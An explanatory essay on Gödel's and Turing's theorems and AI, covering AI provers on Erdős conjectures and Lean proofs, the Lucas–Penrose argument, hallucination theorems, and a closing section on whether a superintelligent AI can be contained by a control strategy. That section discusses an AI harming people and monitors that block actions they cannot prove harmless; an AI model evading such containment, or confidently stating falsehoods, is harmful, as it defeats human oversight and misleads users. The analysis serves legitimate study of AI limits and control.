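A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and reached the spending limit on the other 66. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent over $220,000 on less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. It solved two of those five in only one attempt out of three, so some of its failures were due to chance. A total of 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced no solutions.

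Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, by anyone and by any means. Astra had failed on 15 of those 17 under the fixed budget. Independence can't explain these 15 failures, because the problems have solutions. Nobody knows whether it explains the failures on the other 51.

Other recorded failures came from misreported results and faulty proofs, not from the difficulty of the search. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The three proofs that OpenAI withdrew a year later contained plain errors or gaps that readers could find. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three came from the group without Lean proofs.

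Formal proofs can fail in a different way, when the code is correct but proves something other than the paper's claim. In a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard counted 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a similar mismatch that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

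A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores could seriously underestimate the models' ability for this reason. This problem may be temporary, since The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's last theorem in eleven days.

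None of these cases involves independence, but the 51 unsolved conjectures are weaker evidence than they seem. An attempt on a conjecture independent of Lean's axioms would end at the spending limit, just as an attempt that needed another $100 would.

### What a prover does with an independent statement

Suppose a prover works on a statement that its theory neither proves nor refutes. It tries one argument after another, and each fails for its own reason. None of these failures shows that the next argument will fail. Without a resource limit, the prover would go on forever.

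No program can recognise every independent statement and stop the prover, because running it alongside searches for a proof and a refutation would decide which statements the theory proves. A person or an AI may still recognise independence in particular cases, as logicians have done.

Adamczewski and Bloom mention that one famous problem on their list, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, may be independent. It asks for the fewest colours we need to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each is a separate conjecture in the benchmark.

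In 1951 Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved that if the plane needs more than five colours when points one unit apart must have different colours, then some finite set of its points does too. A program can search for such a set, using Tarski's method for the real numbers to determine which patterns of unit distances are possible. If "five colours are enough" were false, the search would eventually find a counterexample, and ZFC could prove the statement false. So if the statement is independent of ZFC, it is true, but a prover confined to ZFC could never prove it.

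### What Lean's approval means

A proof assistant fixes a theory in advance. Besides its built-in rules, Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they let us treat statements that imply each other as equal, group related objects together and treat them as equal, and pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses no other axioms, and Epoch's checker rejects any submission that uses others.

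In 2019 the logician Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's theory is as strong as ZFC together with axioms for any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is a size so large that the sets built up below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent. It can also prove that the 215-state machine, which its builders checked with some help from language models, never halts. If ZFC is consistent, it can prove neither statement.

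Lean likewise can't prove its own consistency. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The Lean community blog describes this formal proof as "relative to set theory", and some such qualification is unavoidable. If a checker never accepts a false proof, the theory it checks is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem any proof that the checker never does so has to assume something the theory can't prove. Using several checkers protects against a different danger, a bug in one of them. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

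Gödel's theorems limit a language model and its proof checker together. An article in The Indian Express applies them to the model itself, arguing that language models rest on statistics, which is itself a formal system. But a language model can write any sentence, including false ones, and nothing ties it to one consistent theory. Lean, as the checker, will accept only theorems of its own theory, however good the model becomes.

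### Independence proofs by AI

Proving that a statement is independent of ZFC is a different task from proving or refuting it. An independence proof needs at least the assumption that ZFC is consistent, which Lean's theory can prove. By 2020, Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn had formalised the independence of the continuum hypothesis in Lean, without AI.

OpenAI's October release includes a claimed independence result about the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once. The axiom implies the partition principle, which says that if we can map a set A onto a set B, then A contains a copy of B. We get the copy by picking, for each member of B, one member of A that maps to it. Whether the principle implies the axiom had been open for over a century, and according to OpenAI's manuscript, it doesn't.

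Karagila, a specialist in the axiom of choice, had promised a bottle of whisky to whoever settled this question. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026), he writes that he can usually skim a paper in his field and see its strategy, but he found this one muddled and impossible to follow. He refused to spend more time on it and didn't examine the enormous Lean code that came with it. The code could make his reading of the paper unnecessary, but given Buzzard's count, someone first has to confirm that it states the right theorem.

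The same release includes a claimed proof that no program, including the AI system that produced the proof, can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. Koymans and Pagano's theorem had left this version of Hilbert's tenth problem open. Leech and colleagues explain that the 62-page argument avoids the step where earlier attempts had failed, which was using an equation to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The argument relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

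AI has also helped with the history of the subject. Claude took a couple of days to analyse 16 of Gödel's workbooks, written in an obscure shorthand, for a team at the University of Helsinki. Gödel said in 1966 that he had proved the independence of the axiom of choice in the 1940s, before Paul Cohen, but he couldn't reconstruct the proof from his notes. In a press report quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the historian of logic Jan von Plato says that Gödel was "just one step away". One definition was wrong, and Gödel had written down the right one two years earlier. This is a reading of difficult notes, and other historians will want to check it.

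### Could an AI choose new axioms?

A reasoner needs a new axiom to settle a question that its axioms leave open. None of the results in the table is known to have needed one. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function mostly combines ideas that people had already toyed with.

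Set theorists judge a proposed axiom partly by its fruitfulness. In 1947 Gödel suggested that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences and solve so many problems that mathematicians would have to accept it, much as physicists accept a successful theory. One verified consequence concerns infinite games, in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that in every game of a wide class, one player has a winning strategy. Five years later he proved this in ZFC alone for the Borel games, which make up a large part of that class.

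An AI prover could test candidate axioms much faster than people can, by deriving consequences from them, looking for proofs that don't use them, and searching for contradictions. It could do this in Lean as it stands, because "if the axiom holds, then so does this theorem" is an ordinary statement that can be proved without new axioms.

Rewarding fruitfulness alone would be dangerous, though, because an inconsistent axiom gives a short proof of every statement. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed, in good faith, a very strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts the axiom of choice. An AI trained to settle as many questions as possible would have a reason to favour such axioms until someone found the contradiction.

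Avoiding contradictions isn't enough to make an axiom true, since a consistent theory can include a false axiom such as "PA is inconsistent". If an axiom implies that some programs stop and others run forever, it can be right only if they do. Running the programs can't confirm all of these implications, so an AI would choose axioms using the same sort of evidence as set theorists, though it would have more of it. If a program made all the choices, the incompleteness and undecidability theorems would still apply to that program.

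Even this standard doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, because the hypothesis has no consequences for whole numbers that a calculation could test. An AI might persuade mathematicians to adopt an axiom that settles the hypothesis by showing that the axiom is useful elsewhere. But the AI could be right about the hypothesis only if the question has an answer, and set theorists disagree about whether it does.

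## A philosophical argument from Gödel: Lucas, Penrose and their critics

The theorems limit any reasoner whose conclusions a program could list. Some people argue that human mathematicians can see, for any given program, a truth it cannot prove, so no program could list the conclusions of a human mind. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known version of this argument in 1961, and the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose has defended others since 1989. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities, even in principle. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument think it fails, though they disagree about where.

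### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presents the argument as a game. His opponent is a mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine. The mechanist has to name a particular machine that can do everything Lucas's mind can.

1. The machine follows definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal theory F.
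2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, F doesn't prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. Lucas can see that G(F) is true.
4. So Lucas can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of his mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine the mechanist names, so no machine is a complete model of his mind.

The mechanist can't escape Lucas's argument by adding G(F), or a whole sequence of Gödel sentences produced by some rule, because the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence. Turing objected in 1950 that beating one machine this way doesn't mean beating all machines at once. Lucas replies, correctly, that he doesn't need to beat them all at once, because the mechanist claims that some single machine matches the mind. Lucas only has to find a fault in each machine the mechanist names.

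### What Lucas would have to know

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", and F can prove this conditional too if it has as much arithmetic as PA. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Computers can also check the reasoning. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson published proofs of both incompleteness theorems that the proof assistant Isabelle had checked.

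To get from the conditional statement to G(F), Lucas has to know that F is consistent. We have good reasons to think that PA is consistent, but the mechanist's F would include everything that a mathematician could ever prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a theory with a short description is consistent. He takes PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This theory is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and when he wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

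The same is true of any other checkable universal statement, since PA can refute it if it is false. A person who could tell whether any given theory was consistent could therefore settle all such statements, as an oracle for the halting problem could. Koellner objects that Lucas can't assume this ability, because it already implies that the mind can do something no program can.

Lucas saw the difficulty and answered that "the machine is consistent, provided we are". If the mechanist insists that the machine matches Lucas's mind, and Lucas knows that his mind is consistent, Lucas can infer that the machine is consistent. But his inference relies on the mechanist's assurance that the two match, which the machine does not have. If we give the machine the corresponding information by adding "F is consistent" to its axioms, it can also prove G(F).

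Lucas would reply that the addition makes it a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. By that standard, his own mind also became a different one when the mechanist gave him the assurance. He denies this because he thinks a conscious mind can reflect on itself without an extra part. Perhaps it can, but then he has assumed the difference between minds and machines that he set out to prove.

### A machine that can't identify itself

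In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from the same considerations. He argued that a person might be a machine but, if so, could not know which one.

Suppose F lists exactly the statements of arithmetic that I could ever prove. If I could prove that everything on the list is true, I could prove that F is consistent, and so I could prove G(F). But G(F) isn't on the list, so I can't prove that everything on it is true. This is no reason to think that F doesn't exist, and an F as complicated as a brain would be difficult to check anyway.

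Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that there would be no contradiction if a brain scan revealed which machine I am. F covers only what I can work out by reasoning alone. If scientists scanned my brain, extracted F and convinced me that it was reliable, I could accept G(F) on their evidence. I would then know something that F can't prove, but I would have learned it from outside evidence, as a computer also could.

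### Do human mistakes matter?

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent theories. Since people contradict themselves, a mechanist can reply that the mind is an inconsistent machine, as Putnam once suggested to Lucas in conversation. Lucas answers that our contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. An inconsistent theory proves everything, whereas people reject many statements and take something back when they notice they have contradicted themselves. Penrose (1996), replying to critics, also says that mathematical errors are correctable and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle.

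This is a reasonable answer to anyone whose whole case rests on human error. Chalmers doesn't want to rely on error either. He points out that if human error were the only flaw in the argument, no sound theory could match what people can do in arithmetic, and our ability to recognise Gödel sentences would depend on our being unsound, which he finds hard to believe. History also partly supports Lucas. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that the axioms in Frege's book on the foundations of arithmetic led to a contradiction. Mathematicians replaced the axioms instead of deriving whatever they liked from them.

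But the same history shows that mathematicians can trust an inconsistent theory for years. They remove the contradictions they find, and nobody can say how many they have missed. Lucas admits that we can never be completely certain of our consistency, but says we can *decide* to be consistent by resolving to eliminate any contradiction that appears. Such a resolution doesn't provide the knowledge that step 3 requires, and a programmer could give a machine the same policy.

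Lucas also claims, not quite correctly, that a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them would still be subject to Gödel's results. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. A program that does this for every checkable universal statement is right in the limit, because it eventually withdraws exactly the false ones. The statements it keeps include the Gödel sentence of every consistent theory, and no program can list exactly those statements.

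So a machine that corrects its mistakes can end up with beliefs that no formal theory captures, although it never knows which of its beliefs are final. Human mathematicians are in the same position if their errors are merely correctable. Lucas could still construct a harder sentence for this kind of machine, one equivalent to "the machine will not settle on accepting this sentence". But to see that the sentence is true, he would have to know that the machine never settles on a falsehood, so his argument has the same gap as before.

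Penrose also argues that if errors were what saved the mechanist, there would have to be a "conspiracy" that stopped every computational procedure from removing the errors from a certain finite set of statements. No conspiracy is necessary, because for any finite set, some program can store a list of the errors and remove exactly those. The mathematicians may just be unable to prove which program does so.

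### Penrose's first argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the argument to the methods that mathematicians share, whereas Lucas had applied it to one person's mind. He developed it further in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following some algorithm, and let F be the corresponding formal theory.
2. Mathematicians accept a proof only if they can see that each step is right. So they could see that F's axioms are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths.
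3. They would then know that F is consistent and that G(F) is true.
4. F doesn't prove G(F), so F doesn't capture their methods after all.

Chalmers and Koellner accept that mathematicians can't be using an algorithm that they can prove to be sound. But mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to prove it is sound, and Penrose needs step 2 to rule this out. Chalmers objects that a program that simulated a mathematician's brain would look nothing like a logic textbook. We could convert it into axioms and rules, but one of the "rules" might be as complicated as the brain itself. Each line of a published proof can be obvious even though the brain process that makes it seem obvious is too complicated for anyone to verify.

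Penrose concedes that such an algorithm is logically possible but finds it very implausible. It would have to reliably answer questions that go beyond the axioms of set theory. Such questions were no use to our ancestors, so he doubts that natural selection would have produced the algorithm. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity isn't computational.

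The first half of that explanation is plausible, but a general capacity might well be computational. The language models that solved open problems in 2026 acquired their abilities through training, and nobody wrote their mathematical methods in by hand. Much of what they learned from was human mathematics, so they don't show how the first mathematicians could have arisen, but they do show that a program can acquire skill in advanced mathematics without its developers understanding how it works.

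The logician Solomon Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he writes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Gödel's theorem gave him no further reason to think so. A machine that proves theorems by listing all possible proofs works nothing like a mathematician, who relies on rules of thumb, insight and experience and can check a proof only after finding it. Today's language models don't go through all possible proofs in order either. But Gödel's theorem concerns which statements a reasoner can prove, regardless of how it finds the proofs, and insight and a mechanical search could in principle lead to exactly the same theorems.

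Feferman also found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a consistent theory's Gödel sentence to it always produces another consistent theory. A counterexample is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence implies that the theory is consistent, and therefore that PA is too, which contradicts the false axiom. So a reasoner who keeps adding Gödel sentences needs to start from a theory that is correct, not just consistent. Feferman thought that correcting the errors would not change Penrose's main case.

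### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which, as Chalmers noted, most reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to see by inspection that F is sound. In Penrose's 1996 version, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that is open to human beings".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. We are supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
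3. Therefore the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
4. But I have just proved "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". If I am F, then F can prove this as well, so F′ can prove G(F′).
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so I am not F. The argument works for any F, so no formal theory captures my methods.

Chalmers took this argument much more seriously than the first. He concluded, partly through discussions with Daryl McCullough, that the mistake is in the claim "my methods of proof are sound". If a reasoner is completely certain of its own consistency, a contradiction follows even if we don't assume it is a machine.

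The reason is essentially Löb's theorem, applied to beliefs. Suppose a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, knows what it believes, and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can see that believing S would lead it to a contradiction, so it concludes that it doesn't believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S, which leads it to believe a contradiction.

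The proof doesn't assume that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs, so a mind that used some uncomputable process would face the same contradiction. Penrose therefore can't attribute the contradiction to the assumption that he is a machine. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes a review by McCullough, who concluded that the argument shows a limit on how well anyone can reason about their own reasoning, not a way in which computers are inferior to people.

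Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if we consider only checkable universal statements. He imagined a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This reasoner can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because neither that belief nor the sentence S is a checkable universal statement, so it never has to assert either.

The reply avoids Chalmers's contradiction, but Penrose's imaginary reasoner can safely trust itself because it already has an oracle, and whether people have anything like one is what is in dispute. If I am F, then "F is consistent" *is* a checkable universal statement, and I can't prove it unless F is inconsistent. Penrose has shown at most that nobody can be a machine and also be certain, by proof, of being a sound one. A mechanist can accept this and say that if I am F, I am not entitled to be certain that my methods are sound.

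Logicians have also tried to write the argument out formally. In 2003 Stewart Shapiro pointed out that it seems to use a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth itself. Without restrictions, such a notion leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". He argued that the usual restrictions either break Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Stern shows in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Per Lindström also judged the argument inconclusive, but remarked in 2006 that it was less clear exactly why.

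### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle, or both.

Let K be the set of all statements that an idealised human mind could prove, given unlimited time and paper, and assume that they are all true. If some machine lists exactly the statements in K, then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal theory, so by the first incompleteness theorem it leaves out some truth of arithmetic. K doesn't contain the negation of that truth either, because the negation is false, so no human proof could ever settle the statement. Therefore, if human proof could settle every statement of arithmetic, no machine lists K.

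Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that every mathematical problem has a humanly discoverable answer, but he didn't claim to have proved either. He also thought that both halves of his disjunction counted against materialism, the view that everything is physical. If the mind surpasses every machine, he reasoned, it must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable for people, he argued, mathematics can't be purely a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what it creates. The second inference is doubtful, since people invented the rules of chess but don't know whether White can force a win.

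Koellner examined the disjunction with a formal system called EAT, which adds to PA the notions of truth and of what an idealised mind can prove. He gave this mind generous powers to make things as easy as possible for Lucas and Penrose. It knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It draws every logical consequence of what it knows, proves only truths, and knows what it has proved. The logician William Reinhardt had shown in the 1980s that a system of this kind proves Gödel's disjunction. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also established what such a system can prove about three forms of mechanism.

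| Claim about the idealised mind | What EAT can prove |
|---|---|
| Some program produces exactly the statements that the mind can prove | EAT doesn't refute it (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some such program exists | EAT doesn't refute it (Carlson) |
| There is a particular program that the mind knows to be such a program | EAT refutes it (Reinhardt) |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Someone may know that one of their colleagues sent an anonymous letter without knowing which one. Koellner suggests that the early arguments against mechanism made this mistake. A mind can't know which program it matches, but this doesn't imply that no program matches it. The principles of EAT don't even rule out a mind knowing that it is a machine.

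These results show that no argument from the principles of EAT can prove that the mind isn't a machine, though they don't show that it is one. Koellner thinks these principles cover everything Lucas and Penrose explicitly assumed in the early arguments. A successful argument would need some further principle about what the mind can prove.

Penrose's second argument requires a more powerful notion of truth. In a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner used the system DTK, in which sentences can refer to their own truth or provability. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. DTK also neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction. This remains so if the mind is given stronger powers of proof, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same under any plausible change to the theory of truth.

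Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejected on the grounds that the sentences in them lack a definite truth value. They argue that the steps become legitimate if we interpret these sentences as being about arithmetic only, though they still find Penrose's argument partly inconclusive.

Koellner is sceptical about the idea of an idealised mind. George Boolos raised a similar doubt in a comment that Feferman quotes with approval. He said it is not at all obvious what it means to say that the human mind is a finite machine, or how a machine would have to represent it. K contains every statement that people could prove with unlimited time. But mathematicians change their minds, adopt new axioms and learn from each other, and they might have accepted different axioms if their history had been different,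 so there may be no single set K for a machine to match. In that case, we might learn very little about real people from Gödel's disjunction, even though it is provable in Koellner's system.

### Computers that answer Gödel's questions

Lucas thought that a sufficiently complex machine might one day become unpredictable, begin to have a mind of its own and answer Gödel-type questions correctly. He would then no longer call it a machine, because its behaviour would not follow from the workings of its parts. In his view, we would have found a second way to create minds, besides having children. This definition of a machine makes his thesis hard to test, because any computer that passed the test would no longer count as one.

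Penrose thinks a computer might imitate much of what mathematicians do but should eventually fall short of what human understanding can achieve. He has continued to defend his argument, including in a 2006 lecture for the centenary of Gödel's birth, and in interviews in the 2020s he has repeated that computers do not understand what they are doing.

Nobody has yet found a checkable universal statement that people can establish and computers can't. Lean can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. This shows that a computer can go beyond ZFC in the same way as a human mathematician, by accepting a stronger theory that can't prove its own consistency. It doesn't show that an AI system can find such axioms by itself, because people chose Lean's axioms.

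A language model can also explain why G(F) is true if F is consistent, and can say that F is probably consistent. Lucas can say little more than this. He would add that he understands the argument and the model doesn't, but Gödel's theorem is not about understanding.

### What would have to be true of the brain

If the mind surpasses every program and depends on the brain, the brain must contain some process that no program can simulate. That would make the brain a hypercomputer, and no accepted theory of physics implies that it is one. Penrose accepts that a new theory is necessary. He proposes that a quantum system in a combination of two states falls into one of them by itself, after a time that depends on how different the gravitational fields of the two states are. He also suggests that the choice between the states is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff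 propose that these events occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

Every part of this proposal is uncertain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surrounding warm tissue would destroy such quantum states in microtubules within about 10^−13 seconds, far too quickly to affect nerve signals, which last about a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated that the states could last up to a billion times longer, which is still shorter than a nerve signal. In 2020 physicists in an underground laboratory in Italy reported finding none of the radiation that a related theory of gravitational collapse predicts. Penrose's own version doesn't predict this radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out.

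An uncomputable process in the brain would also have to favour correct answers to mathematical questions, and the rest of the brain would have to be able to use those answers. Being uncomputable is not enough, since even coin tosses produce uncomputable sequences. Feferman, who disclaimed any expertise in physics, called this part of Penrose's project "entirely quixotic".

Even a halting oracle in the brain would not fit Penrose's argument well. He acknowledges that Gödel's method also works against machines that can consult an oracle. If we could always see the truth that a given system misses, the same reasoning would show that we surpass those machines too, then machines with a stronger oracle, and so on. No particular uncomputable process in the brain would then be powerful enough to explain what Penrose thinks mathematicians can do.

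## Arguments that undecidability caps AI or makes it impossible to verify

Lucas and Penrose used the theorems to argue that people surpass every machine. Other writers accept that the theorems apply to AI and conclude either that there is a limit to how capable AI can become or that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI is safe.

### Claims of a cap

In 2026 RBC-Ukraine, citing the outlet Futura, reported that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) would still be a computing system and so would obey Turing's theorem, however fast its processors or large its data. It also reported that the theorem refutes the "technological singularity", by which it meant the expectation that self-teaching machines will eventually solve every problem. The Indian Express also doubted, based on Gödel's theorems, that AI could become "a perfect guide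 for decision-making".

The theorems apply to any AI on a digital computer, so no such AI will solve every problem. But an AI could become far more capable than people without solving every problem. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, although nobody has worked out perfect play.

RBC-Ukraine also reported that some mathematical problems are unsolvable in principle for machines, which treats an undecidable family of questions as a single hard question. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overstates the theorem by arguing that Turing machines, and therefore artificial agents, can't predict the outcome of their algorithms without running them. Termination provers often predict that a loop will stop without running it.

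### Theorems about hallucination

Several papers argue for a more specific cap, that language models will always hallucinate, meaning that they will always state some falsehoods as fact. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim from the halting problem in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

Let h be a language model that takes any program and its input and always prints 1 for "halts" or 0 for "runs forever". Suppose h is wrong for only finitely many program-input pairs. Then we could build the following program.

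1. It stores a table of the questions that h gets wrong, with the right answers.
2. Given a question, it looks in the table and prints the stored answer if there is one.
3. Otherwise, it runs h and prints h's answer.

This program would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so h is wrong about infinitely many questions. The contradiction follows if such a table exists, even if we don't know which questions belong in it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer with probabilities. If a model gave the right answer a probability above one half on all but finitely many questions, a table of the exceptions would again give a program that decides the halting problem.

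Both proofs are correct, but they assume the model answers every question. A model that may reply "I don't know" can avoid all errors, as some tools that check whether programs halt do. The table argument then shows that a model that is never wrong must leave infinitely many halting questions unanswered.

Mohsin and colleagues count refusal as incompleteness, a different kind of failure from hallucination. Shi and colleagues count it as hallucination. Their measure of hallucination on a halting question is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the right answer. A model that tosses a coin scores ln 2, about 0.69, on every question. A model that always admits it doesn't know has p = 0, so its score is infinite. An honest refusal therefore scores worse than a random guess, which is the reverse of what most users want.

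Infinitely many errors can also be a tiny share of the answers. There are infinitely many powers of 2, but only 30 of them are among the first billion whole numbers. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler proved that in one programming language the share of errors can't approach zero as programs get longer, but the minimum share they guarantee may be very small.

Mohsin and colleagues also prove that for any list of models that a program can produce, there is a set of questions on which every model on the list gets at least one wrong. They define the right answer to question i as something other than what model i replies. A program can work out these answers by running each model and changing its reply, so a model that isn't on the list could get them all right. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there is any question every model must get wrong.

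They next claim to prove that each model on the list fails infinitely often. Their proof matches question k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when we divide k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof as written shows only one failure for each model. We can repair it by using a list in which every model appears infinitely often.

Shi and colleagues propose an "absolute escape" from these limits, in which the model consults an oracle. They treat retrieval, where a model looks up documents before answering, as such an oracle. A halting oracle would remove the errors by definition, but no collection of documents contains the answers to all halting questions, so retrieval helps with questions that somebody has already answered.

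Hallucination matters most in practice on those questions. When a model invents a date in a biography, someone could have looked up the real one. Mohsin and colleagues list ordinary causes for such errors, including gaps and mistakes in the training data, and benchmarks that reward guessing by marking "I don't know" as wrong. Developers can reduce errors with these causes, and the halting theorem does not limit how far.

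### A limit that binds people too

The table argument assumes nothing about h except that a program can compute its answers. If a program could also compute the answers of an idealised mathematician, or of a whole university, then they too would get infinitely many halting questions wrong or leave infinitely many unanswered. People would be exempt only if their brains did something that no program can, and the evidence for that is very weak.

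A limit that applies equally to people and machines doesn't imply that AI will end up near the human level. The speed of light limits both bicycles and spacecraft, but spacecraft are far faster. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's standard axioms, so those axioms already implied the result during all the years mathematicians failed to prove it. Nobody knows how many other open problems have proofs that people have missed.

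The theorems justify some predictions about a superintelligence, such as that it won't have a general method for predicting what programs do. But people have no such method either, so this limit isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence could outwit them.

### The harm problem

The argument about verification starts from the same theorem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that R will harm people on input D, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to solve the "harming problem", which is to decide, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm people.

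They show that this family of questions is undecidable by a reduction from halting, using the wrapper from the proof of Rice's theorem with a harmful action in place of "print 7". The program runs a Turing machine T on an input I, in isolation from the outside world, and then carries out a fixed harmful action. It harms people exactly when T stops on I, so a method that answered every question about harm would decide the halting problem.

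So far the theorem is about all programs, very few of which are AI systems. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine and that D can include any input for one, because R and D are "arbitrarily complex". There are then as many different questions about a single AI system as there are programs, one for each input, and no program can answer all of them.

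The definition of containment requires a strategy to stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. The theorem shows only that no strategy can do both for every program and input. A strategy that allows only actions it can prove harmless will stop every harmful action, but it will also block some harmless ones.

The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the paper, goes much further. It reports that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Co-author Iyad Rahwan explains there that a containment program might never finish, and that an observer couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. A time limit would remove this doubt if the AI had to wait for approval and the program refused whenever time ran out. The program would again refuse some harmless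 actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify programs by restricting them, but argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change must use a general programming language and take the whole world as its input. This is a claim about what makes an AI useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. The claim may be true, but it is weaker for systems with more limited jobs.

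They also concede that approximate methods exist, and that at best we would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. This is too pessimistic for a single program, because a proof can leave no error at all if the specification and the assumptions about hardware are right. A small error rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average over many programs. If a method is wrong about one program in a million, the failures could be concentrated among unusual programs, such as a superintelligence.

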